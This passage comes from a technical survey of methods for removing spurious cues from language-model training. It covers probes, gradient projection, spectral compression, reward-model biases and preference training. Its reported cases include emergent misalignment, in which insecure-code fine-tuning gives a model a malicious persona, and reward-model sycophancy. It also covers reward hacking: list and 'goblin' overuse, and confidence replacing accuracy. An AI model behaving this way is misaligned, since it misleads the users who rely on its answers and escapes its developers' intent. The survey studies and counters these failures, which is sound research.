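| **MMLU** (academic subjects) | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| **OpenBookQA** (elementary science) | 19.0 | 16.2 |

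The improvement on MMLU is notable because the training contained only mathematics. But there was no gain on GSMIR, the benchmark closest to the training subject, and the loss on OpenBookQA remained large. The comparison also lacks a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so part of the improvement may come from better general reasoning rather than practice with misleading hints. The same may be true of the rise in accuracy from 83.9% to 88.2% on a set of altered competition problems.

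### How much distractors affect newer models

The largest effects come from older models. Chatziveroglou and colleagues tested models from 2024 on GSM8K problems followed by Wikipedia pages, financial reports and news articles that filled up to 90% of the space available for a prompt. GPT-4o's score fell by 62.5 points. The score of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell by 3.6 points, which is two problems out of 56. Adding a few harmless details about the people in a problem did not change GPT-4o's score. The sample was small and each condition used a new random selection of problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

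Misleading hints affect stronger models more than these results for irrelevant text would suggest. When Zhang and colleagues gave other models hints written by their trained 4-billion-parameter model, GPT-5.1's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 39.6% to 35.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 78.4% to 73.2%. Both models did worse on all seven. The largest drop was for Gemini 3 Flash on olympiad-level problems, from 67.2% to 54.3%.

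GPT-5.1 probably ran with little or no extended reasoning in this test, since it solved only 43.3% of the clean problems from a 2024 competition, while the small trained model solved 74.3%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash date from 2025, and stronger models have since come out. The effect on those models could be smaller, but improvements in mathematics alone do not establish that.

So the general claim that one irrelevant sentence derails the best models, reasonable in 2023, is out of date. The GSM-DC scores of GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta describe models from early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones either. The weakness to text that argues for a wrong approach has lasted longer. A model has to evaluate such text before it can dismiss it.

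### Replacing events with symbols

A problem's subject matter can be a cue. If the conclusion of a logic puzzle is true in real life, a model can answer "yes" without following the argument. *Causality-aware post-training*, which Gui and Ji introduced in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025), removes this kind of cue by replacing the events in a problem with letters.

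GPT-4o-mini first finds the events and replaces them with placeholders. In a causal question, "husbands set the alarm" might become "symbol 1 = 1" and "husbands do not set the alarm" might become "symbol 1 = 0". A program then assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder so that no letter can become a cue. The model trains on the rewritten problems with their reasoning and answers, and new problems go through the same conversion before they reach the model.

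Gui and Ji tested this on PrOntoQA, which requires logical deduction, and CLadder, which asks questions about cause and effect. Each has an everyday version, a version with events swapped so that the statements conflict with common sense, and a version with meaningless names. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 100 everyday examples that included the reasoning:

| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | With symbols |
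|---|---|---|
| **PrOntoQA, everyday** | 99.5% | 87.5% |
| **PrOntoQA, swapped** | 70.8% | 82.5% |
| **PrOntoQA, meaningless** | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| **CLadder, everyday** | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| **CLadder, swapped** | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| **CLadder, meaningless** | 62.7% | 69.4% |

On PrOntoQA, the method raised accuracy by 12 points where common sense misleads and lowered it by 12 where common sense helps. That loss exceeds the 3% limit that Gui and Ji give for everyday problems. With 90% of the data used for training, accuracy where common sense helps fell only from 100% to 99.5%, while accuracy on the swapped version rose from 74.0% to 93.0%. Adding more ordinary examples had barely helped on the swapped version, because they all contained the same cue.

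The gains on CLadder probably have another cause, because ordinary fine-tuning did no worse on the swapped version than on the everyday one and so showed little sign of using a common-sense shortcut. Replacing long descriptions with letters may have made the problems easier to learn from a small sample. With 90% of the data, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly better on the everyday and swapped versions.

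The conversion also requires someone to decide that the events do not matter. Lin and colleagues proved that this kind of judgement cannot be derived from the data. It is easy to make for formal logic, but in a restaurant review, replacing "the food was cold" with a letter would remove the information that matters most.

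## Removing the cue from a model's representations and weight changes

Reweighting and added examples change the data a model learns from. Developers can also reduce the cue's influence on the model's answers by changing how the model represents its input, or by editing the weight changes that training produces.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) look for a *representation* (a set of features computed from the input) on which the same classifier is best in every *environment*. An environment is a part of the training data with its own source or conditions. In their example, cows stand on green pastures in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of the pictures from another. Developers usually shuffle such data, which removes the evidence that the link between cows and grass varies between countries.

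Suppose two websites supply equally many reviews. The model's reading of the content is right 90% of the time on both, while a cue word matches the label 95% of the time on the first and 85% on the second. In the combined data the cue also matches the label 90% of the time, so ordinary training gives it as much weight as the content. The best weight for the content is 2.20 on each website, as it was for the 1,000 reviews, but the best weight for the cue is 2.94 on the first and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 on the second. If the representation includes the cue, no single classifier is best on both websites.

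In symbols, the method chooses a representation Φ and a classifier w that minimise

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin over v of Rₑ(v∘Φ) for every environment e,

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e. Because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty and minimise

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

Here Φ is the whole predictor and w is a single number that multiplies its output. The derivative is zero if making all predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the error in that environment. For a model that relies only on the cue word, with a weight of 2.20, the derivative is −0.11 on the first website and +0.11 on the second. For a model that relies only on the content, it is zero on both. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) applies the idea to language models by treating the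 body of the network as Φ and the final layer that predicts words as w.

### Too few environments

Invariant risk minimization needs many environments if there are many cues. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed data with core features, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features, whose relation to the label depends on the environment. They assumed unlimited data, so the failures they found are not due to small samples. With linear representations, the method finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraints and has a lower training error than the right one, so the method selects it.

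For example, suppose the training reviews come from two websites and contain two cues. In positive reviews, the cues have average strengths of 1 and 3 on the first website, and 3 and 1 on the second. In negative reviews the signs are reversed, and the random variation is the same everywhere. Each cue's average strength differs between the websites, but their sum averages 4 in positive reviews on both, so a classifier that uses the sum looks as reliable as one that uses the content. It would fail on a new website where both correlations reverse. A third training website would reveal the problem, unless its averages also added up to 4.

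Two sources were enough to separate shape from colour in Lin and colleagues' coloured digits, but this was a favourable case because colour was the only cue. Ordinary text contains many words, topics and styles that could be cues, and few datasets come from that many distinct sources.

More environments may not be enough when the representation is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the core features on almost all of the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model elsewhere. Its penalty is close to zero, but in an environment that differs enough from the training ones, it relies on the cues, and its accuracy is close to zero if the cues' correlations reverse. They proved that such a predictor exists and looks nearly optimal, but not that training would find it. The penalty also measures only whether rescaling the predictions would help.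 *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that training with it can miss the stable rule even in a toy problem with two binary features, and then do worse than ordinary training.

### Projecting a cue out of the activations

If someone can name the cue, separate environments are unnecessary. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a review contains "ambiance". The probe's weights form a vector w, and *projection* removes the part of the activations x that lies in its direction:

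x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and w = (0.6, 0.8). A review with the cue word has activations (3, 1), and a review with the same verdict but without the word has (0, −3). Their weighted sums are 2.6 and −2.4, so the probe can separate them. Subtracting 2.6w from the first and −2.4w from the second moves both to (1.44, −1.08), so later layers receive the same input for both reviews.

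Projection also removes any other information that lies in that direction. If the direction (1, 0) represented the verdict, its cosine with w would be 0.6, and projection would remove 36% of its squared length. The verdict would lose nothing if its direction were at right angles to w. This may partly explain why erasing word overlap did so much more damage than erasing exclamation marks in Joshi and colleagues' experiment.

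One projection is often not enough, because a model can represent the same property in several directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a new probe on the projected data, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe can predict the property. In a test on word vectors associated with men or women, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The method therefore suits the input to a final linear layer, which cannot use the remaining non-linear information. If the method is applied earlier in a language model, later non-linear layers might recover the cue. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using the gradients of a non-linear probe to decide what to remove.

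If a cue correlates with the label, a probe for the cue will partly learn the label. In their classification experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on examples from a single class, which should reduce this problem.

*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to remove the cue instead of calculating a projection. The cues are topics, such as food in restaurant reviews. A classifier learns to recognise the topic from a language model's representation of a review. A second network, the content extractor, learns to change the representation so that this classifier assigns equal probability to every topic. The extractor could achieve this by giving all reviews the same representation, so a third network learns to reconstruct the original, and the extractor's training penalises reconstruction errors.

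In the last stage, another small network maps the original and extracted representations to new ones and is trained to make these similar, much as some consistency training does with activations on clean and cued prompts. The loss is max(0, 1 − cos − M), where cos is the cosine similarity of the new representations and the margin M sets how much topic information may remain. On test reviews whose topics did not predict the label, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.5% for films and from 89.3% to 91.5% for restaurants and other businesses. Without the reconstruction step, the second figure was 79.8%.

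Kocak and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but GPT-4o had labelled the topic of every review. The extractor is also trained to stop one particular classifier from detecting the topic, so a new classifier might still detect it. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same weakness in earlier adversarial methods.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, a 2025 method, applies projection during training. As Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, a developer labels directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. This protects against a known concept but also removes any useful information in those directions.

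### Encoding a cue without using it

A model can hold information about a cue without using it to choose an answer. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) trained linear probes on BERT models debiased with product-of-experts training and similar methods. The probes predicted whether a hypothesis used only words from its premise.

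They measured how easily a probe could recover the cue by how far the activations reduced the number of bits needed to transmit it. In a balanced dataset, each example costs one bit without the activations, so a *compression* of 4 means a quarter of a bit per example. The table gives compression on MNLI, together with accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads:

| Training method | Compression | HANS accuracy |
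|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| **Product of experts** | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| **Confidence regularisation** | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| **Debiased focal loss, small biased model** | 4.8 | 75.3% |

All the methods made BERT more robust to the cue and also made the cue easier to recover. Compression, which is higher when the cue is easier to recover, was only 1.9 before any fine-tuning. Strengthening debiased focal loss raised it further. Across several cues and datasets, compression and robustness were positively correlated in every comparison but one of the seven, negation words in MNLI, although each comparison covered only six to eight models. On SNLI, however, two of seven methods improved HANS accuracy without making word overlap easier to recover.

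Perhaps a model has to recognise high word overlap to treat those pairs more carefully. The debiased and ordinary models differed little on nine tests of other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, so the debiased models had not become more informative in general. The result undermines the use of probes to test robustness, because a successful probe does not show that a model relies on the cue. Nor does a failed linear probe mean the cue is gone, as Ravfogel and colleagues showed with a neural network.

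*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) proposes a measure that should better reflect whether a model uses the cue. At each layer, one probe learns to predict the task label and another learns to predict the cue. *Entanglement* is the absolute cosine between the two probes' weight vectors, |w₁·w₂| / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖). It is zero when the vectors are perpendicular and 0.6 in the two-dimensional example.

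In one experiment, negative film reviews appeared in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on clean reviews was 93.2% when none of the 2,000 training reviews followed this pattern and 49.0% when 99% did. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. A second cue put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones, and a third was word overlap in MNLI.

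Singh's remedy penalizes the model when its final-layer activations vary together along the task and cue directions. The following accuracies are for test data where the cue is absent or uninformative, after training on 10,000 examples with a shortcut ratio of 99%. The larger training set probably explains why Llama's starting accuracy for capital letters is 69.6% here rather than 49.0%.

| Cue and model | Ordinary training | With penalty | Just Train Twice |
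|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital letters, Llama** | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| **Capital letters, Gemma** | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| **Word overlap, Llama** | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| **Word overlap, Gemma** | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |
| **Speaker label, Llama** | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| **Speaker label, Gemma** | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

The penalty helped when the cue was capital letters or word overlap, but not when it was speaker labels. Probes could recover the speaker label almost perfectly, yet its entanglement with the task was already below 0.01 after ordinary training. Just Train Twice had few errors to upweight when the cue was capital letters, because Llama's first training run got only 7 of the 10,000 examples wrong.

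These results need replication. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Entanglement also predicted harm less well in the separate runs that varied the shortcut ratio. Llama's entanglement was similar for speaker labels and word overlap, at roughly 0.09 to 0.15, but its accuracy gap between data with and without a helpful cue was about 30 points for speaker labels and 15 for word overlap.

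### Blocking the largest part of a weight change

Methods for editing activations mostly work at one or a few layers, but a shortcut may involve many more. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some parts of image classifiers on data with a cue and the other parts on data without it. No single block of layers accounted for all of the lost accuracy. Early layers mostly encoded the cue, while later ones mostly lost core features, and the pattern varied between datasets and architectures. If language models are similar, removing the cue at one layer would not restore what other layers had failed to learn.

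Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead intervene on weight changes throughout the model, and their method does not require anyone to name the cue. They use *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small change ΔW to add to each weight matrix. *Singular value decomposition* splits such a change into components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

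Each component reads its input along one direction, vᵢ, and writes its output along another, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The method assumes that the spurious factor is in the largest component because the factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, whereas the task consists of many different skills. Learning to link the factor to the task also requires a large change, since the original model did not associate the two.

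Suppose the spurious factor and the task each push with a total strength of 1, but the task's push is spread evenly over 25 independent components. Strengths combine as the root of a sum of squares, so each task component has a strength of 1/√25 = 0.2, and the spurious factor is five times as strong as any one of them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error in finding the spurious factor shrinks as the task becomes more varied and the spurious association more surprising.

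The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find the largest component of each weight change, keep its directions u and v, and discard the fine-tuned weights.
3. Fine-tune again from the original model, replacing each gradient G with G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

The third step prevents the model from adding to this component but leaves the original weights unchanged. A model that already used the factor for legitimate purposes can keep doing so, which is the main difference from concept ablation.

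The main test concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Earlier research found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same code did not have this effect when the training data presented it as educational. This suggests the models trained without that framing had learned a malicious persona along with the coding task.

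Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code and collected 100 answers to each of eight general questions. They also tested a version of their method that used labelled answers to find the direction. Writing insecure code is the intended task in this experiment, so a high figure in the last column means that the model learned it.

| Training method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code on coding prompts |
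|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary fine-tuning** | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| **Concept ablation, best version** | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| **Gradient projection, labelled direction** | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| **Gradient projection, largest component** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Blocking the largest component removed all measured misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding behaviour. If that component had represented the task, blocking it should have lowered the coding score much more. Blocking the labelled direction left 0.6% misaligned answers after one pass through the data, but misalignment returned after two, apparently because the model learned to represent the persona along other directions. The two measures of misalignment differ so much for ordinary fine-tuning that 4.0% is the more meaningful baseline. Although none of the 800 answers were misaligned, the true rate could still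 be a few tenths of a percent.

In a second test, 2.7% of answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters were misaligned after it was trained on bad medical advice. The method reduced this to 0.5% without changing the model's score for following the style of the medical training data. Applying projection only when the model answered questions reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5 and the model refused more often.

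The third test used financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's rate of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, while with the method the rate rose only to 39.7%. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with the method and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. But the original model had scored 1.69, so fine-tuning made the advice worse in both cases. A method that merely weakened the effects of fine-tuning would therefore have improved both figures relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

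These assumptions may fail when the intended task is itself simple and uniform, such as always answering in French, because the largest component may then represent the task rather than the cue. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the component and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it.

### Dropping the small parts

*Spectral compression* removes the other end of the decomposition. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned all the weights of three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and computed the change in each matrix, ΔW = W_tuned − W_base. They then kept only the k largest components and added them back to the original weights:

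W_new = W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ.

This requires no further training. If a matrix has 1,000 components and the developer keeps 10%, only the 100 largest remain.

They tested the models on toxic comments, natural language inference, duplicate questions and fact verification. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, dropping small components narrowed the accuracy gap between examples where the cue helps and examples where it misleads. The gap shrank by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than two points. Keeping 5% to 20% of the components worked best. On toxic comments, keeping the smallest components or a random selection worked much less well, so the benefit depends on which components are kept.

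Sun and Troitskii suggest that the large components of a weight change hold broadly useful patterns, while the small ones hold weaker, less consistent cues. Part of the improvement may simply come from moving the model back towards its original state, since compression removes most of the weight change. In an extreme case, they added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive ones. Fine-tuning on these reviews reduced accuracy on a balanced test from about 87% to 51%. Compression then both improved accuracy and narrowed the gap, as the model returned to its original behaviour. On toxic comments, by contrast, the gap narrowed while accuracy stayed at the fine-tuned level, which is better evidence that compression removes the shortcut selectively.

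Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free, but they chose how many components to keep by measuring the gap between groups. A developer without group labels could compress the model but would not know how much to compress it.

One method blocks the largest components of the weight change and the other drops the small ones, and each may suit its own case. A malicious persona that runs through every training example should produce a large, consistent change, while word overlap misleads in only some examples and competes with a useful task signal. The type of fine-tuning also matters. Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA models kept a large gap at every update size they tested, perhaps because a small update forces the task and the shortcut into the same few components. A component's size therefore does not show whether it is spurious, so dropping the small components could leave a persona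 untouched, and blocking the largest could remove the task.

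## Reward models and reinforcement learning that do not favour the cue

In reinforcement learning, any cue that earns a higher score will become more common in a model's responses. For open-ended requests, the score usually comes from a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. If the reward model uses a cue such as length, bulleted lists or a confident tone as a shortcut, the language model learns to produce that cue.

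### How a reward model comes to favour lists

A reward model gives each response a score s. It is usually trained on the assumption that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned only this preference from the pairs would add ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 to the score of a response with a list. If two responses were otherwise equal, people would pick the one with a list about two times in three, but the reward model would score it higher every time.

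To test reward models trained on this dataset, the researchers had a language model rewrite responses to add one feature and keep the rest the same. The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People liked these versions too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs, so the 89.5% figure is limited evidence of a fault. For jargon and vague claims, they disagreed on more than half. The training data favoured jargon only slightly, with annotators choosing the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one response had it. *From Lists to Emojis*, a 2024 study of format bias, likewise found that a reward model developed a strong preference for a format when less than 1% of its training data was biased.

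Efforts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can create a bias against them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). An older model favoured the verbose answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter this preference, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was verbose.

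All five reward models also favoured a confident tone. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models also remained sycophantic. On questions that a model could answer correctly by itself, it favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

### How further training exploits the preference

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one response contains a cue the reward model overvalues.

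Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. It usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model π₀. For a prompt x and response y, the best possible result is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

Suppose the original model uses lists in 20% of its responses, β is 0.1, and lists affect the reward only through the bonus of 0.64, which reflects a two-to-one preference for lists among annotators. Training multiplies the odds of a list by e^6.4, or about 600, which raises the share of responses with lists from 20% to 99.3%.

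OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced much of the overuse to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

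The habit also spread to prompts that did not ask for the personality, where mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion during training. It probably spread further when some of the model's own responses were used for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which showed the habit too.

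### Crome: listing what should count

Many remedies start from a list of suspected cues. Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts from a list of what makes an answer good:

1. A large language model lists the *causal attributes* of a good answer, such as factual accuracy, relevance and clarity.
2. It rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute, with as few other changes as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one.
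3. Pairs of answers also appear with an unrelated question and the label "tie".
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a question about mortgage rates. Both answers are about the benefits of exercise, but one is long and full of lists and the other is short. Neither is useful, so the model should score them equally. A model that rewards length will score the long one higher, which exposes the bias without anyone having to name length as a cue.

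The reward model then minimises

−Σ ln σ(s_w − s_l) − λ Σ ½[ln σ(s₁ − s₂) + ln σ(s₂ − s₁)].

The first sum covers the original comparisons and the rewritten pairs, where s_w is the score of the preferred answer and s_l is the score of the other. The second sum covers the ties, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much they count. A tie contributes 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training brings the two scores closer.

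These ties teach a reward model only that length should not matter between two useless answers. The model could fit them and still give relevant answers a bonus for length. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between relevant answers, using a language model to rewrite the worse answer so that it matched the better one in content but kept its own style. Those ties worked best on a benchmark of rewritten inputs, while ties with unrelated questions worked best on ordinary comparisons. Every kind of tie improved on training without ties.

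The main test was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The results below are for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
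| **RRM** | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| **Crome** | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

When the model read both answers together, Crome averaged 87.8% and RRM 82.5%. Across three base models and both designs, Crome beat RRM on safety in all six comparisons, by 6.5 to 12.4 points, but did worse on hard chat in three of them.

Part of the gain in safety may come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the new pairs, because its rewrites also train the reward model on Gemini's standard of harm. Crome still beat RRM, by 85.2% to 82.5%, when the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the pairs. But Gemma is three times the size of the reward model, so its pairs may also have given Crome knowledge that RRM lacked.

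reWordBench rewrites RewardBench's inputs in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome did best on 21 of them. It lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%, so most of Crome's lead on the rewritten inputs comes from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

In best-of-N tests, a language model answered 2,985 prompts and GPT-4 compared the responses that each reward model picked. With four candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28.0% of cases and RRM's in 14.1%, with ties in the rest. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. Crome's margin grew because there were fewer ties. It won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at every N, even though a larger N should expose more rare cues and might therefore be expected to increase a more robust reward model's advantage.

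*From Lists to Emojis* found that GPT-4 itself favours certain formats, which also makes it an unreliable judge here. Crome's consistent gains in best-of-N selection on mathematics problems are firmer evidence, since those answers are either right or wrong.

### Correcting known cues, and what happens next

Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy requires a list of cues. They added training pairs in which the version with more of a cue always loses. This reduced reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and roughly halved the gap between how often models and people preferred the altered versions, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. It did not harm accuracy on RewardBench. Unlike Crome's ties, which train a model to ignore a cue, these pairs train it to penalise the cue, so too many of them could produce the reversed length preference that Fein and colleagues found in newer models.

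Fein and colleagues instead apply projection to a reward model that has already been trained. They take the difference between the average activations for two sets of responses, such as verbose and concise correct answers, and remove that direction from the activations just before the layer that computes the score. In best-of-N selection on mathematics problems, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

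Projection worked less well for cues that carry useful information. Removing directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model. In another, where stated confidence had been more informative, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. A weaker projection avoided that loss. For sycophancy, the researchers found no setting that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

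A *length penalty*, which subtracts points for each token (a word or word piece), is simpler still. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41% while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

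The researchers use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where a model that can no longer gain reward from one cue learns to exploit a related one. Dropping a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" shortens an answer and also raises its score from reward models that favour confidence. The rise in confidence fits this explanation, but the much larger fall in accuracy could have another cause, such as the model having less room to work out an answer. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

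Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a benchmark with a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another cue, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the formula for the best model that reinforcement learning can produce includes the original model π₀ as well as the reward, so the same corrected reward model can help one language model and harm another.

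They also retested a published correction for length. Across all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter responses. For three of the four, the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

None of the 30 studies of such remedies in the survey reports enough to rule out substitution. The survey recommends testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N selection or a short training run on at least two language models, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. By this standard, win rates like Crome's are not enough on their own.

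### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO compared

Developers can also train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. *Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs only single responses marked as good or bad.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared both with supervised fine-tuning. They planted a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples. For instance, the good answers to questions about a document always contained a date, or the right answers to mathematics problems always lay between 1 and 5. The table gives average accuracy for three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, first with 10% and then with 90% of examples affected:

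| Task and pattern in the good answers | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics: certain common words** | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| **Mathematics: results from 1 to 5** | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| **Documents: certain common words** | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| **Documents: a date** | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| **Documents: found late in the text** | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
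| **Documents: always "no answer"** | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| **Instructions: a three-word vocabulary** | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

On two other instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero regardless of the method. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task, with DPO and KTO stronger in mathematics and supervised fine-tuning stronger on documents.

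The table is weak evidence that DPO resists spurious cues. DPO's scores barely change with the pattern or the share of affected examples, but the same would happen if DPO had hardly changed the models. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate (the size of each training step) about seven times that of DPO and four times that of KTO. The comparison omits the models' scores before training, which would help to distinguish resistance from a lack of learning. Each figure also comes from a single training run per model.

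The clearest effect is the fall from 47% to 11% when 90% of the target answers were "no answer". Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its targets, including any flaw that most of them share.

### Making the cue useless for earning reward

Reinforcement learning does not need a reward model when a program can check the answers, as in Seirênes. Wang and colleagues use questions with checkable answers in *Epistemic Independence Training*, which teaches a model to resist claims about what other people think. Each training question has two options and a claim such as "90% of people believe option B is better". The claim supports the right answer in half of the questions and the wrong one in the other half, so it does not help to predict which answer is right.

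The reward has three parts. The model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for a response in the required format, with its reasoning followed by a readable answer. The third part, the independence term, depends on the cue:

- When the cue is wrong, the model gains γ₁ for the right answer and loses γ₁ for following the cue.
- When the cue is right, the model loses γ₂ for a wrong answer and gains nothing extra for a right one.

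The training algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Lamparth and colleagues also used. For each prompt, the model writes G responses, and each response i receives an *advantage*, the difference between its reward and the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/G) Σⱼ Rⱼ.

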